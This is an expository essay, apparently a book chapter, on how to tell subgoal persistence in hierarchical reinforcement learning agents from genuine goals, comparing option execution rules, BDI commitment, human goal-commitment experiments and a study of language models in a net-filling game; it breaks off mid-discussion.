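1. Freeze the trained weights, so that nothing the agent experiences during the test can change them.
2. Run the agent under call-and-return and save the states in which it is partway through an option.
3. Restart the simulator many times from each saved state, once with the running option and once with each alternative, using per-step reselection after the first move. Average the task reward to get a value for each option.
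4. Keep the states where some alternative beats the running option by more than a chosen margin.
5. Put the agent back in each of these states under per-step reselection, and record whether it chooses the old option again.

The persistence rate is the share of the kept states in which the agent continues with its current subgoal. Under call-and-return, the rate would be 1 wherever the termination function is 0, regardless of what the agent had learned. In the slipped cell, the agent chooses by correct values and turns south as soon as it has the choice, so its rate there is 0.

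The restarts are necessary because many top-level policies pick the option with the highest learned value, except when they explore at random. A researcher who used those values to decide which option was better would get a rate of 0 for every such agent, even one whose training had left it with a strong bias towards the doorway that hurt its performance.

The check also needs a control, because most top-level policies take only the current state as input, with no record of which option was running. If such an agent chooses the east doorway from the slipped cell, it would have done so even if it had been walking south when it got there. It favours the doorway, but it isn't sticking with something it started. To tell the two apart, the researcher can bring the agent into the same cell with the south option running. An agent that tends to repeat whichever option it had is persisting, which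 requires its policy to have some memory.

All this assumes that the agent's boundary leaves out the execution rule.

### Why interrupting never lowers value

Interruption is a milder change than per-step reselection, because the agent keeps its option unless $Q(s,o)$ is below $V(s)$. Sutton and colleagues' theorem covers this case.

Take a top-level policy $\mu$ that runs under call-and-return, and let $Q$ and $V$ be its true values. Now imagine an agent that may interrupt its first option but then goes back to call-and-return for good. On some runs it never interrupts, and it does exactly what the original agent would have done. On the others it breaks off in some state $s'$ and chooses again, which is worth $V(s')$. The original agent would have ended the option in $s'$ with probability $\beta(s')$ and otherwise carried on, so its prospects there were

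$$\beta(s')\,V(s') + \big(1-\beta(s')\big)\,Q(s',o) \;\le\; V(s').$$

The inequality holds because the agent interrupts only where $Q(s',o)$ is lower than $V(s')$. In the slipped cell, $\beta$ is 0, so the left side is 0.21 and the right side is 0.25.

Letting the agent interrupt one option therefore never makes it do worse. The same reasoning applies to the second option, the third, and so on. With discounting, what happens after the first $n$ options matters less as $n$ grows, so in the limit an agent that may always interrupt does at least as well as the original agent from every state. It does strictly better from any state where it has some chance of interrupting.

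The theorem holds for any set of options and any $\mu$ that depends only on the current state. The state must include everything that affects what happens next, and the options' own policies must stay unchanged. $Q$ and $V$ need to be correct only where the agent interrupts, since it doesn't have to take every opportunity to do so. The proof also ignores any time or computation the comparison takes. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) proves a corresponding theorem for tasks that never end, where the agent maximises its average reward per step instead of a discounted total.

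Interrupting options before they end can save many steps. In one example from Sutton and colleagues, an agent crosses an open plane using seven options, each of which leads straight to a landmark. Under call-and-return execution, which runs every option to its end, the agent takes 600 steps. With interruption it takes 474, because it cuts the corners, and the best possible path takes 425. In another example, the agent must move a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to a standstill at position 1, and a second takes it on to position 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. Under call-and-return, the mass slows almost to a halt at position 1 and then accelerates again, which takes more than 200 steps. With interruption it goes straight through in 121. Someone watching the call-and-return run might well think that position 1 mattered to the agent.

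The theorem's guarantee for interruption depends on switching only when switching is better, so it doesn't cover per-step reselection in general. Suppose $\mu$ chooses between the east and south doorways by coin toss. Under call-and-return, the agent tosses once and walks to a door. Under per-step reselection, it tosses again after every move and drifts towards the corner between the doors, so it can take much longer to leave the room.

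### Ending a subtask and interrupting it

Sutton and colleagues implement interruption by changing the termination function so that it equals 1 wherever switching looks better. But the designer also used the termination function to give the option its subgoal. A critic could therefore say that the interrupted agent has a different subgoal from the original agent, and that its behaviour doesn't show what the original agent's subgoal was.

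The separate interruption function that Liu and Jing use deals with this. In their framework, the value of a subtask is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t) + \hat{R}(s_T)\right]$$

where $R$ is the subtask's reward at each step, $\hat{R}$ is a reward for leaving the subtask, and $T$ is the step at which the subtask ends. The termination function $\beta$ determines $T$. The interruption function, $\hat\beta$, appears nowhere in this definition, so changing it leaves the objective "reach the east doorway" as it was.

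Liu and Jing also use the exit reward $\hat{R}$ to distinguish two common kinds of subtask. With options, it can be the exit state's value for the whole task, so the option's policy learns to end in a state useful for that task. In systems where a manager assigns subgoals, it can be zero, so nothing beyond the subgoal affects what the worker learns. Two workers could take the same route to the same doorway but have different training objectives, and changing the execution rule would not change either objective.

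### One grid, four returns

In Liu and Jing's small grid, call-and-return gives an expected return of −12 and per-step reselection gives −11, but two other results matter more here. The agent starts at cell (4,0), near the bottom right, and has to reach the exit at (0,8), in the top left corner. A block of wall fills the middle, so the agent must take the left or the right corridor. Each move gives a reward of −1. At any point the top-level policy can choose between two subgoals, the cells five moves away in either direction around the wall, and the lower-level policy always takes the shortest path to the chosen one.

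When the agent enters the bottom-left corner, (0,0), it has a 50% chance of jumping to (0,2). When it enters the bottom-right corner, (5,0), it has a 50% chance of jumping up the corridor to (5,8), five moves from the exit.

The best policy for call-and-return goes left, with (0,1) as its first subgoal. If the jump takes the agent past it to (0,2), the agent steps back down to (0,1) before going up again, so it needs twelve moves with or without the jump. Under per-step reselection, the same policy picks a new subgoal further up as soon as the agent lands on (0,2). The agent therefore needs ten moves with the jump and twelve without it, or eleven on average.

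The best policy for per-step reselection goes right, because the jump there is much bigger. The agent reaches the corner in one move. If it doesn't jump, it steps out and back in at a cost of two moves, as often as necessary. The expected number of extra moves is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \left(\tfrac12\right)^{i+1} 2i = 2,$$

so with the last five moves to the exit the total is $1 + 2 + 5 = 8$.

Under call-and-return, this same policy does worst. Its first subgoal is (5,4), halfway up the right corridor. If the agent jumps to (5,8), it walks four cells down to (5,4) and then back up, so it takes thirteen moves to reach an exit that was five moves away.

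| Top-level policy trained for | Run under call-and-return | Run under per-step reselection |
|---|---|---|
| Call-and-return | −12 | −11 |
| Per-step reselection | −14 | −8 |

An agent trained and run under call-and-return gets −12, which is 4 less than the best available. Liu and Jing split this loss in two:

$$\underbrace{(-8)-(-12)}_{4} \;=\; \underbrace{(-11)-(-12)}_{1\text{ from execution}} \;+\; \underbrace{(-8)-(-11)}_{3\text{ from training}}$$

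Of all the behaviour in this grid, the walk back down from (5,8) looks most like devotion to a subgoal, and it disappears when the rule changes. The −11 agent is harder to interpret. It is free to choose at every step and still goes left, although going right and reselecting would save three moves. Under the rule it trained with, going left took twelve moves and going right took fourteen, so it never had reason to learn to go right. Its learned preference could be mistaken for a lingering attachment to the left-hand subgoals.

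Liu and Jing proved that the ordering in this example ($-8 \ge -11 \ge -12 \ge -14$) holds for every two-level hierarchy if each top-level policy is the best one for its own rule. With three or more levels, per-step reselection by the top level can lower the value of the whole task, because a middle level may pursue a different reward from the level above it. They rule this out by requiring that the top level can choose any subtask that the lower levels can.

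### The same trained agents under two rules

The grid example is a calculation, but Liu and Jing also trained agents in the four rooms. They used the option-critic method of Bacon and colleagues, in which the agent learns its options along with everything else. With probability $p$, a move goes to a randomly chosen open neighbouring cell. This may be the cell the agent wanted, so moves are slightly more reliable than in the original four-room grid. In a second version, the agent can also land on a random free cell anywhere in the grid.

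They saved checkpoints of ten policies in each setting at intervals during training, and ran every checkpoint for 35 episodes under each rule. The figures below are for $p = 1/3$ and average the checkpoints from episodes 910 to 1,000. They show the mean number of steps to the exit and the standard deviation across the ten policies.

| Setting | Call-and-return | Per-step reselection, same weights | Two-stage retraining | One-stage retraining |
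|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, four options | 48.8 ± 38.8 | 41.8 ± 35.1 | 34.0 ± 27.2 | 16.5 ± 1.8 |
| Slips, eight options | 28.9 ± 4.4 | 23.4 ± 3.2 | 18.0 ± 2.2 | 16.8 ± 2.1 |
| Random relocation, four options | 138.4 ± 34.6 | 110.2 ± 29.9 | 104.9 ± 73.4 | 72.7 ± 17.3 |
| Random relocation, eight options | 131.3 ± 27.7 | 104.8 ± 18.5 | 69.6 ± 10.6 | 69.1 ± 11.6 |

With four options and slips, changing only the rule saves 7 steps out of 48.8. The spread is very large because some of the ten policies were far worse than others. But each policy is compared with itself under both rules, so the overlap between the two columns matters less than it appears to. In all twelve settings that Liu and Jing tried (three values of $p$, with four or eight options, with and without relocation), the same weights took fewer steps on average under per-step reselection. The savings ranged from about 6% to 28%.

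Part of the saving may come from cutting random choices short rather than from dropping bad subgoals. In these tests, the agents chose an option at random a tenth of the time. Under call-and-return, a bad random choice lasts until the option ends, while under per-step reselection it lasts for one move. A test without random choices would separate the two effects.

The retraining columns are harder to interpret. In the two-stage method, agents train under call-and-return for 500 episodes. Their options are then frozen, and the top level keeps learning under per-step reselection. In the one-stage method, agents gather experience under call-and-return throughout, but the top level learns values for per-step reselection from the start. This also changes how the options train, because their exit reward comes from those values. So the fall from 41.8 to 16.5 probably comes partly from better options,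 not only from a better top-level policy.

Random relocation also affects a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which has to reach a randomly placed target on a map. Its manager sets subgoals and its worker moves the legs. Every ten time steps, there is a 10% chance that the ant is moved somewhere else on the map. Switching the trained agent from call-and-return to per-step reselection raised its success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%, averaged over ten training runs. In one run that Liu and Jing illustrate, the ant was relocated at step 10 and then barely moved until step 23. They attribute this to the old subgoal being so far away that the worker had no effective action for it. With per-step reselection, the manager replaced the subgoal and the ant kept walking. In three robot tasks without random relocation, the gain was only 2 to 3 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since an agent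 has little reason to replace its subgoal if nothing unexpected happens.

These figures measure the extra steps or failures that call-and-return causes. They don't give the persistence rate, which would require counting the agent's choices in states where switching was better. But they show that a good deal of the persistence behind those extra steps and failures can be removed without changing what the agent has learned.

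### Commitment as a setting in planning agents

Designers of planning programs were adjusting subgoal persistence by hand decades earlier. Rao and Georgeff's belief-desire-intention model treats intentions as just as basic as beliefs and goals, so a designer can change when an agent drops an intention without changing the rest of the model.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* sets out three such policies. Under blind commitment, an agent drops an intention only when it believes it has achieved it. Under single-minded commitment, it also drops the intention when it no longer believes that success is possible. Under open-minded commitment, it can drop the intention because it no longer wants the result.

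If each of these agents intends to reach the east doorway and someone bricks it up, the blindly committed agent keeps trying to get there, while the single-minded one gives up once it realises that the way is blocked. After the slip, the doorway is still reachable, so both of these agents walk on to it. An open-minded agent can turn south instead, if it stops wanting the doorway once the doorway is no longer the quickest way out. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal is dropped under the same conditions as a single-minded agent's intention, and Rao and Georgeff described an agent of that kind as "fanatically committed".

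Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated world, described in *Introducing the Tileworld*, to test how much commitment is useful. It places a robot agent in an unpredictable environment, and the settings of both can be adjusted. The robot scores by filling holes, which appear and disappear while it works. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the right strategy for deciding when to reconsider would depend largely on the environment.

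Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified Tileworld. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. These results are consistent with the interruption theorem, which ignores the time an agent spends thinking, whereas in Tileworld the clock keeps running during that time.

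The bold and cautious agents pursued the same holes for the same points. The bold ones stuck to their targets because Kinny and Georgeff had programmed them to, and it would be odd to say that they wanted any particular hole more than the cautious ones did. Call-and-return is the boldest setting on the same scale, and per-step reselection is the most cautious.

### What the walk is worth as evidence

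Probability makes the objection to treating the walk as evidence more precise. Let $G$ be the goal reading, $S$ the strategy reading, and $W$ the observation that the agent keeps going to the east doorway although another option is worth more. If $G$ and $S$ are the only possibilities, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(G \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(W \mid G)\,P(G) + P(W \mid S)\,P(S)}.$$

The numbers that follow are invented, purely to show how the argument works. Suppose that an observer starts out giving the goal reading a probability of 0.2. Under call-and-return the agent is certain to walk on, whichever reading is true, so both likelihoods are 1:

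$$P(G \mid W) = \frac{1 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8} = 0.2.$$

The observer has learned nothing, and the probability would still be 0.2 after a hundred more walks of this kind, or after a walk that wasted fifty moves instead of two.

Now suppose that the agent reselects at every step, and that it would still choose the doorway with probability 0.9 if it had reaching the doorway as a goal, but only 0.1 if it didn't. If it does choose the doorway,

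$$P(G \mid W) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69.$$

If it turns south instead, the probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.03. The check is informative because it could come out either way.

The result depends mostly on the 0.1, the probability that an agent with no attachment to the doorway chooses it anyway, perhaps because of a bad value estimate or a policy that never learned to choose in that cell. If such causes are common enough to raise this probability to 0.5, the same observation raises the observer's credence only from 0.2 to 0.31. Repeating the test with the same frozen weights helps less than one might hope, because an agent with a wrong value for a cell will make the same mistake there every time.

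### Results that mislead

Wrong values are the most likely source of false persistence, and call-and-return training makes them likely in exactly the states the check covers. In the simplest method Sutton and colleagues describe for learning with options, the agent updates the value of choosing an option only after the option ends, and only for the state where it began. It learns nothing about the states in between, so an agent that starts options only at doorways will have no useful values for the middle of a room. In Liu and Jing's small grid, the top level makes decisions in only five cells under call-and-return. Once the rule changes, the agent has to choose in cells where its table may still contain arbitrary initial numbers, and it may pick the old option only because of those numbers.

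Better learning methods avoid this by updating, after every move, the value of every option that might have made the same move. Wan and colleagues point out that interruption is usable only with such methods. Some managers that replace subgoals on a fixed schedule face a further obstacle, because they estimate only a subgoal's value over its full run and have no estimate for one that is half finished. Liu and Jing suggest adding the elapsed time to the subgoal's description so that the manager can learn that estimate.

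Interruption can work well even when the values are imperfect. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues tested it on a simulated aircraft that had to observe as many sites as possible before running out of fuel, while cloud cover changed. Interruption based on exact values earned significantly more reward than completing every leg. In preliminary experiments, crudely learned values did almost as well.

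The pattern of an agent's errors can help show whether they are just noise. Ordinary estimation errors should favour the old option in some states and the alternative in others. If an agent overvalues the east doorway from all over the room, and still does so after plenty of practice at choosing there, noise is a poor explanation. But the overvaluation might be a side effect of how the agent learned, so it would need further testing before anyone called it a goal.

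Near-ties can make an agent seem more or less persistent than it is. If two routes are worth 0.250 and 0.249, an agent loses almost nothing by keeping the worse one, so counting that choice as persistence would inflate the rate. The margin in the procedure is meant to exclude such cases and should be larger than the error in the estimated values. Tiny errors can also make a reselecting agent switch back and forth between two equally good doorways. It then seems to have no settled aim, although a small preference for finishing what it had started would have taken it straight out of the room. Researchers also need to switch off random exploration or exclude random choices from the count.

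The last problem, which the −11 agent illustrates, is that a policy trained under one rule may behave strangely under another. Liu and Jing warn that changing the rule doesn't always improve performance, especially if the top level hasn't finished learning. The obvious remedy is to freeze the options, retrain the top level under per-step reselection, and measure the persistence rate again. If the agent still returns to the old subgoal after long practice with the new rule, unfamiliarity can't be the reason. If it stops, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may have been following a strategy that suited the old rule, or it may have had some attachment to the subgoal that further training on the task reward removed. The rate before retraining is also worth recording, since only that rate describes the agent whose persistence raised the question.

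## What human persistence shows that a fixed rule does not

People also stick with goals after better ones appear, and observers usually take this as a sign of commitment. Someone who sets off for one restaurant and walks past a nearer, equally good one seems to want that particular restaurant. If this inference is sound, people must do something that a program with a fixed execution rule does not. Psychologists have measured human persistence in enough detail to look for this difference.

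### Two restaurants and a push the wrong way

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested people in a situation much like the slip in the four-room grid. Fifty students used the arrow keys to steer a hungry character around a 15-by-15 grid. Two equally good restaurants were the same distance from the start, between 8 and 12 moves away. The instructions were to reach either one in as few steps as possible, and did not mention intentions or commitment. Players knew that each move had a 10% chance of landing the character in the wrong neighbouring cell.

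In the first nine trials these slips were random. In the tenth, after the first move that took the character towards one restaurant and away from the other, the software pushed the character one cell the opposite way. This left the original restaurant two moves further away than the other, the same disadvantage the east doorway had after the slip in the four rooms. Even so, 35 of the 50 players went on to the original restaurant. None of them reported noticing anything different about the final trial.

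Cheng and colleagues also ran the trial 50 times with a simulated agent that chose each move by its expected reward, with a little random noise. The agent never went to the original restaurant. The random slips in earlier trials showed a similar contrast, though the numbers were smaller. When a slip left the two restaurants equally far away, players kept the original in 30 of 41 cases and the simulated agent in 26 of 52. When a slip left the original further away, players kept it in 12 of 14 cases and the agent in none of 10.

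Cheng and colleagues call this goal perseverance, and they looked for two less obvious signs of commitment. In one experiment, barriers created a crossroad. One path led efficiently to a single restaurant, while the other kept both restaurants within reach without being any longer. A reward maximiser has no reason to prefer either path. Twenty new players each completed 240 of these trials. The estimated probability that they took the single-destination path was 86% when they had made four moves before reaching the crossroad, 80% after six moves and 65% after two. After one move or none, it was slightly below 50%, but the difference from 50% could have been due to chance. The researchers call the preference self-binding, after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

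They repeated the experiment online with 61 people, 31 of whom saw crossroads of this kind. These players took the single-destination path 64% of the time after four moves, but 34% when they started at the crossroad. The other 30 saw the same barriers with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both paths stayed open. They had no clear preference (48% after four moves and 45% at the start), so the barrier layout can't explain the result.

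The last experiment was a game in which 20 players ate dots. There were always two dots, and whenever a player ate one, a new one appeared. Each choice was between an old dot, left over from the previous choice, and a new one. At equal distances, players chose the old dot about 57% of the time (odds of 1.34 to 1). They chose the old dot 17% of the time when it was five moves further away than the new one, but chose the new dot only 4% of the time when it was five moves further away. At equal distances, they also set off sooner towards old dots, after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for new ones.

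Cheng and colleagues conclude that players had already decided on their next dot before they reached the current one, which they call temporal leap. A simpler explanation is that players had more time to look at the old dot. The simulated agent showed neither self-binding nor temporal leap.

### The same tests for a call-and-return agent

The simulated agent reconsidered at every step, so these results show only that people differ from a per-step reward maximiser. Checking whether they also differ from a call-and-return agent takes just a little arithmetic.

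The agent has one option for each destination. Each option follows a shortest path, choosing at random when several are equally short, and ends only on arrival. The top-level policy picks the nearest destination and breaks ties with a coin toss.

This agent continues to its original restaurant every time after the push, so it perseveres more than the students did. A designer could match their 70% by giving the option a 0.3 probability of ending after a push. The most striking of the three results therefore doesn't help distinguish commitment from a fixed rule.

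The crossroad is a harder test. Suppose that the single-destination path leads to restaurant A. An agent that is running "go to A" takes this path half the time, because both paths are equally short. An agent that is running "go to B" has to take the open path. If a fraction $h$ of agents reach the crossroad with "go to A" running, then

$$P(\text{single-destination path}) = \tfrac12 h \le \tfrac12.$$

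People took that path 64% to 86% of the time after four moves, a pattern this agent can't reproduce. Giving it a habit, such as always turning right when paths tie, wouldn't help, because the habit would also appear on the control maps. Cheng and colleagues also note that picking one destination and committing to it would produce goal perseverance but not self-binding.

The same formula casts doubt on their explanation of what happened when players started at the crossroad. They interpret the 34% as a wish to avoid commitment before having time to think. But a call-and-return agent that has just tossed a coin between A and B has $h = \tfrac12$, so it takes the single-destination path 25% of the time and the corresponding path on the control maps 50% of the time. Human players took these paths 34% and 45% of the time. Players who picked a restaurant immediately would behave in much the same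 way, without any wish to keep their options open. But immediate choice can't explain why the preference reversed when the crossroad came four moves later.

In the dot game, the result depends on how the designer has divided up the task. If each option covers one dot, the agent chooses afresh after eating it and has no bias. If a single option covers both dots on the screen, the agent always goes to the old dot next, however far away it is. People were somewhere in between, but a mixture of the two designs can be in between as well. Let $q$ be the share of choices on which a two-dot option is running, and $e$ the probability of otherwise picking the further dot by mistake. The human figures for a five-move difference give

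$$q + (1-q)e = 0.17, \qquad (1-q)e = 0.04,$$

so $q = 0.13$. At equal distances, the mixture should choose the old dot with probability $0.13 + 0.87/2 \approx 0.57$, which is what people did.

| Test | People | Reward maximiser | Call-and-return agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original restaurant after the push | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Takes the single-destination path after four moves | 86% in the laboratory, 64% online | No preference | 50% at most |
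| Takes the single-destination path at the start | 34% online | No preference | 25% |
| Chooses the old dot at equal distances | About 57% | No preference | 50% with one-dot options, 100% with two-dot options |

A call-and-return agent with suitable options can reproduce all of these results except self-binding. Other programs can reproduce self-binding too. The same research group has modelled it with an agent that observes its own moves, infers which destination it is probably heading for, and lets that inference influence its next move.

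### Watching one goal and ignoring the others

What makes people give up can also distinguish them from a fixed rule. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people to fill fishing nets. On each trial, the players saw how much crab, octopus and fish was on offer and chose one. A net could hold only one kind of animal, so switching meant emptying it, and only a full net earned a reward. The offers drifted from trial to trial and occasionally jumped, which often made switching worthwhile.

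The researchers compared the players with a near-optimal model that simulated many possible sequences of future offers and chose the animal likely to fill the net soonest. This model predicted people's choices better than simpler rules did, so the players were evidently thinking ahead. But they abandoned their nets less readily than the model did, and their reluctance grew as the net filled.

Players had reason to switch when another animal became plentiful, which Holton and colleagues call temptation, or when their current one became scarce, which they call frustration. Both had less influence as the net filled, but temptation's influence faded more. Players became relatively blind to better alternatives but still noticed when their own goal was going badly.

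A call-and-return agent with the option "fill this net with crab" would ignore both. An interrupting agent with a margin, $m$, would respond to both equally, because it considers only a difference in value:

$$\text{switch if } V(s) - Q(s,o) > m.$$

A better match for people is an agent that compares its current option with a fixed standard, $\theta$, and doesn't look at the alternatives until it has decided to stop:

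$$\text{switch if } Q(s,o) < \theta.$$

Suppose both agents are pursuing crab, and crab and octopus are each worth 0.25, with $m = 0.10$ and $\theta = 0.15$. If octopus rises to 0.37, the agent with the margin switches and the agent with the standard stays. If crab falls to 0.13 while octopus stays at 0.25, both switch. In their later review, Holton and colleagues propose that people use something like the rule with a standard, where the standard is a long-run average or an expected rate of progress. A similar rule describes how foraging animals decide to leave a patch of food.

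This pattern of giving up is evidence against call-and-return and against a simple margin, but a designer could write the second rule in one line. Selective monitoring shows that the person keeps checking how the pursuit is going, which a call-and-return agent never does, but it doesn't prove that the person has a goal.

The players' attention was biased too. In a separate session, Holton and colleagues briefly flashed pictures of the three animals between fishing decisions and asked people to click where each had been. People were faster and more accurate at locating the animal they were collecting, although they knew their answers had no effect on the offers. Those with a larger attentional bias also persisted more (a correlation of 0.50).

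Brain scans linked both biases to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Activity there tracked how full the net was, even between decisions. People whose vmPFC activity tracked this more closely tended to persist more (a correlation of 0.46).

The researchers gave the task to patients with brain lesions (26 according to the abstract, 23 in the lesion analysis) to test whether the region contributes to persistence. Only damage to the vmPFC predicted less persistence. The five patients who had it needed 0.76 fewer trials per net, on average, than patients with damage elsewhere, and did no worse than healthy people of their age. They didn't choose more randomly than the others, so they seem to have switched at sensible moments. Five patients is a small group, but the scans of healthy people had also linked this region to persistence.

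This closely resembles changing an agent's execution rule while leaving its learned values alone. In both cases, persistence shrinks but the ability to choose well survives. So being able to separate persistence from the rest of a system doesn't by itself show that the system had no goal, unless we are prepared to say the same of people. Human persistence differs from call-and-return because it changes what the person attends to while still letting them take in bad news.

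### Commitment before any work has begun

Everyone in the fishing game had something to lose by switching. Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, removed that complication. They showed adults pairs of characters in equal trouble, such as a family of hungry kittens and a family of lost ones, and asked which they wanted to help. The participants learned what helping involved only after they had chosen. Helping the chosen family always took more work, for instance 20 mouse clicks instead of 5, and participants could switch before doing any of it.

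Participants who chose a task before seeing how much work it involved stuck with the harder one on an average of 2.89 of 4 trials. Those who saw the amount of work first picked the harder task on only 1.14 of 4. Children aged four to six, whose tasks were copying a simple or a complicated drawing, averaged 2.81 and 1.14 in the same two conditions, although data collection for the children was still under way.

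Being asked "do you want to switch?" might make people feel they ought to stay. So in a second experiment Chu and Schulz asked the same question on every trial, but on half the trials they first announced that the chosen kittens had already received help. Adults kept the harder task on an average of 0.85 of 2 trials after this announcement, compared with 1.41 when the kittens still needed help. Persistence therefore depended partly on whether the goal was still worth achieving. A call-and-return agent whose option ended only when the drawing or the clicking was complete would have finished the task in both cases.

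Many people did keep helping kittens that no longer needed it. Chu and Schulz also acknowledge that participants may have felt a duty to the animals they had chosen, which would make these goals harder to abandon than most.

Commitment can start before any progress, but progress strengthens it. In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) gave people several goals, each of which paid out only after they had chosen it often enough to reach a target. The best strategy was to pursue the goal most likely to succeed from then on. People did this to some extent, but they also favoured goals on which they had already made progress, even when switching was better. A model in which progress builds up a goal's value, and the value persists from trial to trial, explained their choices better than the alternatives. Aenugu and O'Doherty call this value momentum because it is progress multiplied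 by the rate of progress, just as momentum in physics is mass multiplied by velocity.

### What stubbornness might be good for

All these experiments penalised persistence, but it may be useful outside the laboratory. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton and colleagues illustrate the benefits with the example of someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne for dinner.

Once the cook has decided what to make, they can ignore restaurants and the ingredients for every other recipe, which saves limited mental resources. A housemate can also go out for pasta sheets without any risk that the cook will switch to curry before the housemate gets back.

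Stable goals also protect earlier decisions from passing temptations. People often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one while both are far off, then change their minds when the smaller one is within reach. Someone who plans to cook dinner but passes a takeaway in the evening may be better off not reconsidering.

Finally, a goal can motivate people when the real benefits are too distant or abstract to guide each action. People may play football for exercise and company, but during the match they try to score. A child may work for half an hour on a tower of blocks and knock it down as soon as it's finished. Holton and colleagues propose that in such cases progress towards the goal becomes rewarding in itself, so people may keep going after the goal has stopped serving its original purpose.

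If people persist to save effort or resist temptation, that fits the strategy reading, because sticking with the goal is a means to doing better overall. If scoring has become rewarding in itself, the goal reading fits, because the player is pursuing it as an end, whatever led them to adopt it. A person could persist for all of these reasons at once, which may be why human persistence seems such natural evidence of wanting.

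Holton and colleagues also point out that people who are rigid about a goal can be flexible about how to reach it. If the local shop has run out of lasagne sheets, the cook may drive across town before considering another recipe. An option in hierarchical reinforcement learning is often a fixed, learned routine, so it can be rigid about both the goal and the means. Holton and colleagues cite a study in which people tended to choose goals by habit but made new plans for achieving them, a pattern that a stored routine could not reproduce.

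This combination helps resolve a disagreement about what goals look like from outside. Holton (2024) observes in *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit* that behavioural psychologists have traditionally recognised goals by flexible behaviour, while philosophers and behavioural economists emphasise how inflexible people are about their goals. The psychologists' classic case is Edward Tolman's rats, which had learned one route to food in a maze. When the experimenters blocked that route and opened 18 new paths, 36% of the rats took the path that pointed most directly to the food, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

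The call-and-return agent in the four rooms follows a fixed table of moves, so it has only the inflexible half of this combination. An agent that kept the doorway as its subgoal and planned a new route whenever something blocked the old one would be much more like the cook.

### Sunk costs, switching costs and saved effort

The best-known explanation of human persistence that doesn't involve attachment to goals is the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because they have already spent time, effort or money they can't recover. This effect may contribute to the growing reluctance to empty a half-full net, but it can't explain why adults chose to click 20 times for kittens when they hadn't yet clicked at all.

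Sunk cost also doesn't explain the restaurant game very well. Cheng and colleagues found that players persevered more if they had made more moves before revealing their destination, but those moves had brought the character closer to both restaurants, so switching wouldn't have wasted them. The researchers attribute the effect to longer deliberation, though they did not control how long players deliberated.

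People might also accept two extra steps to avoid the effort of switching from one mental task to another. (Designers can give an artificial agent a similar penalty for switching, called a deliberation cost.) This explanation is harder to dismiss, because every change of plan may take some effort. But switching took very little effort in the kitten experiment, and Holton and colleagues point out that people readily make the effort to find new means to the same end. A general dislike of changing plans would have discouraged the cook from driving across town.

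A closely related idea is that people avoid the effort of thinking about alternatives. This explains goal perseverance well, and Cheng and colleagues allow that it might also explain self-binding, since a path that leads to only one restaurant leaves less to think about. But they point out that some of their maps were empty grids, on which replanning is easy, and that a player has to compare the paths at a crossroad to find out which is simpler.

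The difficulty is not decisive in either case. People may have acquired a general habit of not reconsidering, through learning or evolution, because reconsidering usually takes a lot of effort. They could then apply the habit in a game where reconsidering takes little effort. This version of the strategy reading is compatible with most of the results, and is close to designers' reasoning when they choose call-and-return to save computation.

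Reduced computation explains less well why people persist more around others. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the restaurant game with people who were alone, playing alongside a computer agent or another person, or in a room where someone else was reading a book. Perseverance was stronger in all the social conditions, although nobody needed to cooperate. Sticking to a plan reduces computation by the same amount whether or not a stranger is in the room. The researchers suggest that commitment has social roots, because people who stick to their plans are easier for others to predict.

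None of these explanations covers everything. Sunk costs and momentum help to explain why commitment grows, saved effort helps to explain why people stop looking at alternatives, and the kitten experiment suggests that adopting a goal in itself gives it some extra value. The case for attributing goals to people rests on how these results fit together and on how flexibly people choose their means, with little support from the walk to the further restaurant.

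### Language models and the fishing nets

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave a text version of the fishing game to five language models, 40 times each. Newer models have since replaced most of them, but the results are still useful because each model chose again on every trial. Nothing in the game forced it to continue, so call-and-return can't explain any persistence that appeared.

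The main measure was the indifference point, which is how much better switching must be than staying for a player to be equally likely to do either. It is 0 for an optimal player, positive for one that persists too long and negative for one that switches too soon.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
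| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people | Too few switches to calculate |

Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled people on all three measures, but the data from the original experiment were public and may have been in its training data. Qwen3 32B had a similar indifference point but filled fewer nets and chose worse alternatives, which Molinaro and colleagues attribute to generally poor play. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments to imitate human choices, switched too readily. It also often gave invalid answers, so the researchers had to ask again.

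Claude Sonnet 4.5 was by far the most persistent. It switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and never more than once in a game. By the standard of the restaurant experiment, it would seem to be the most committed player.

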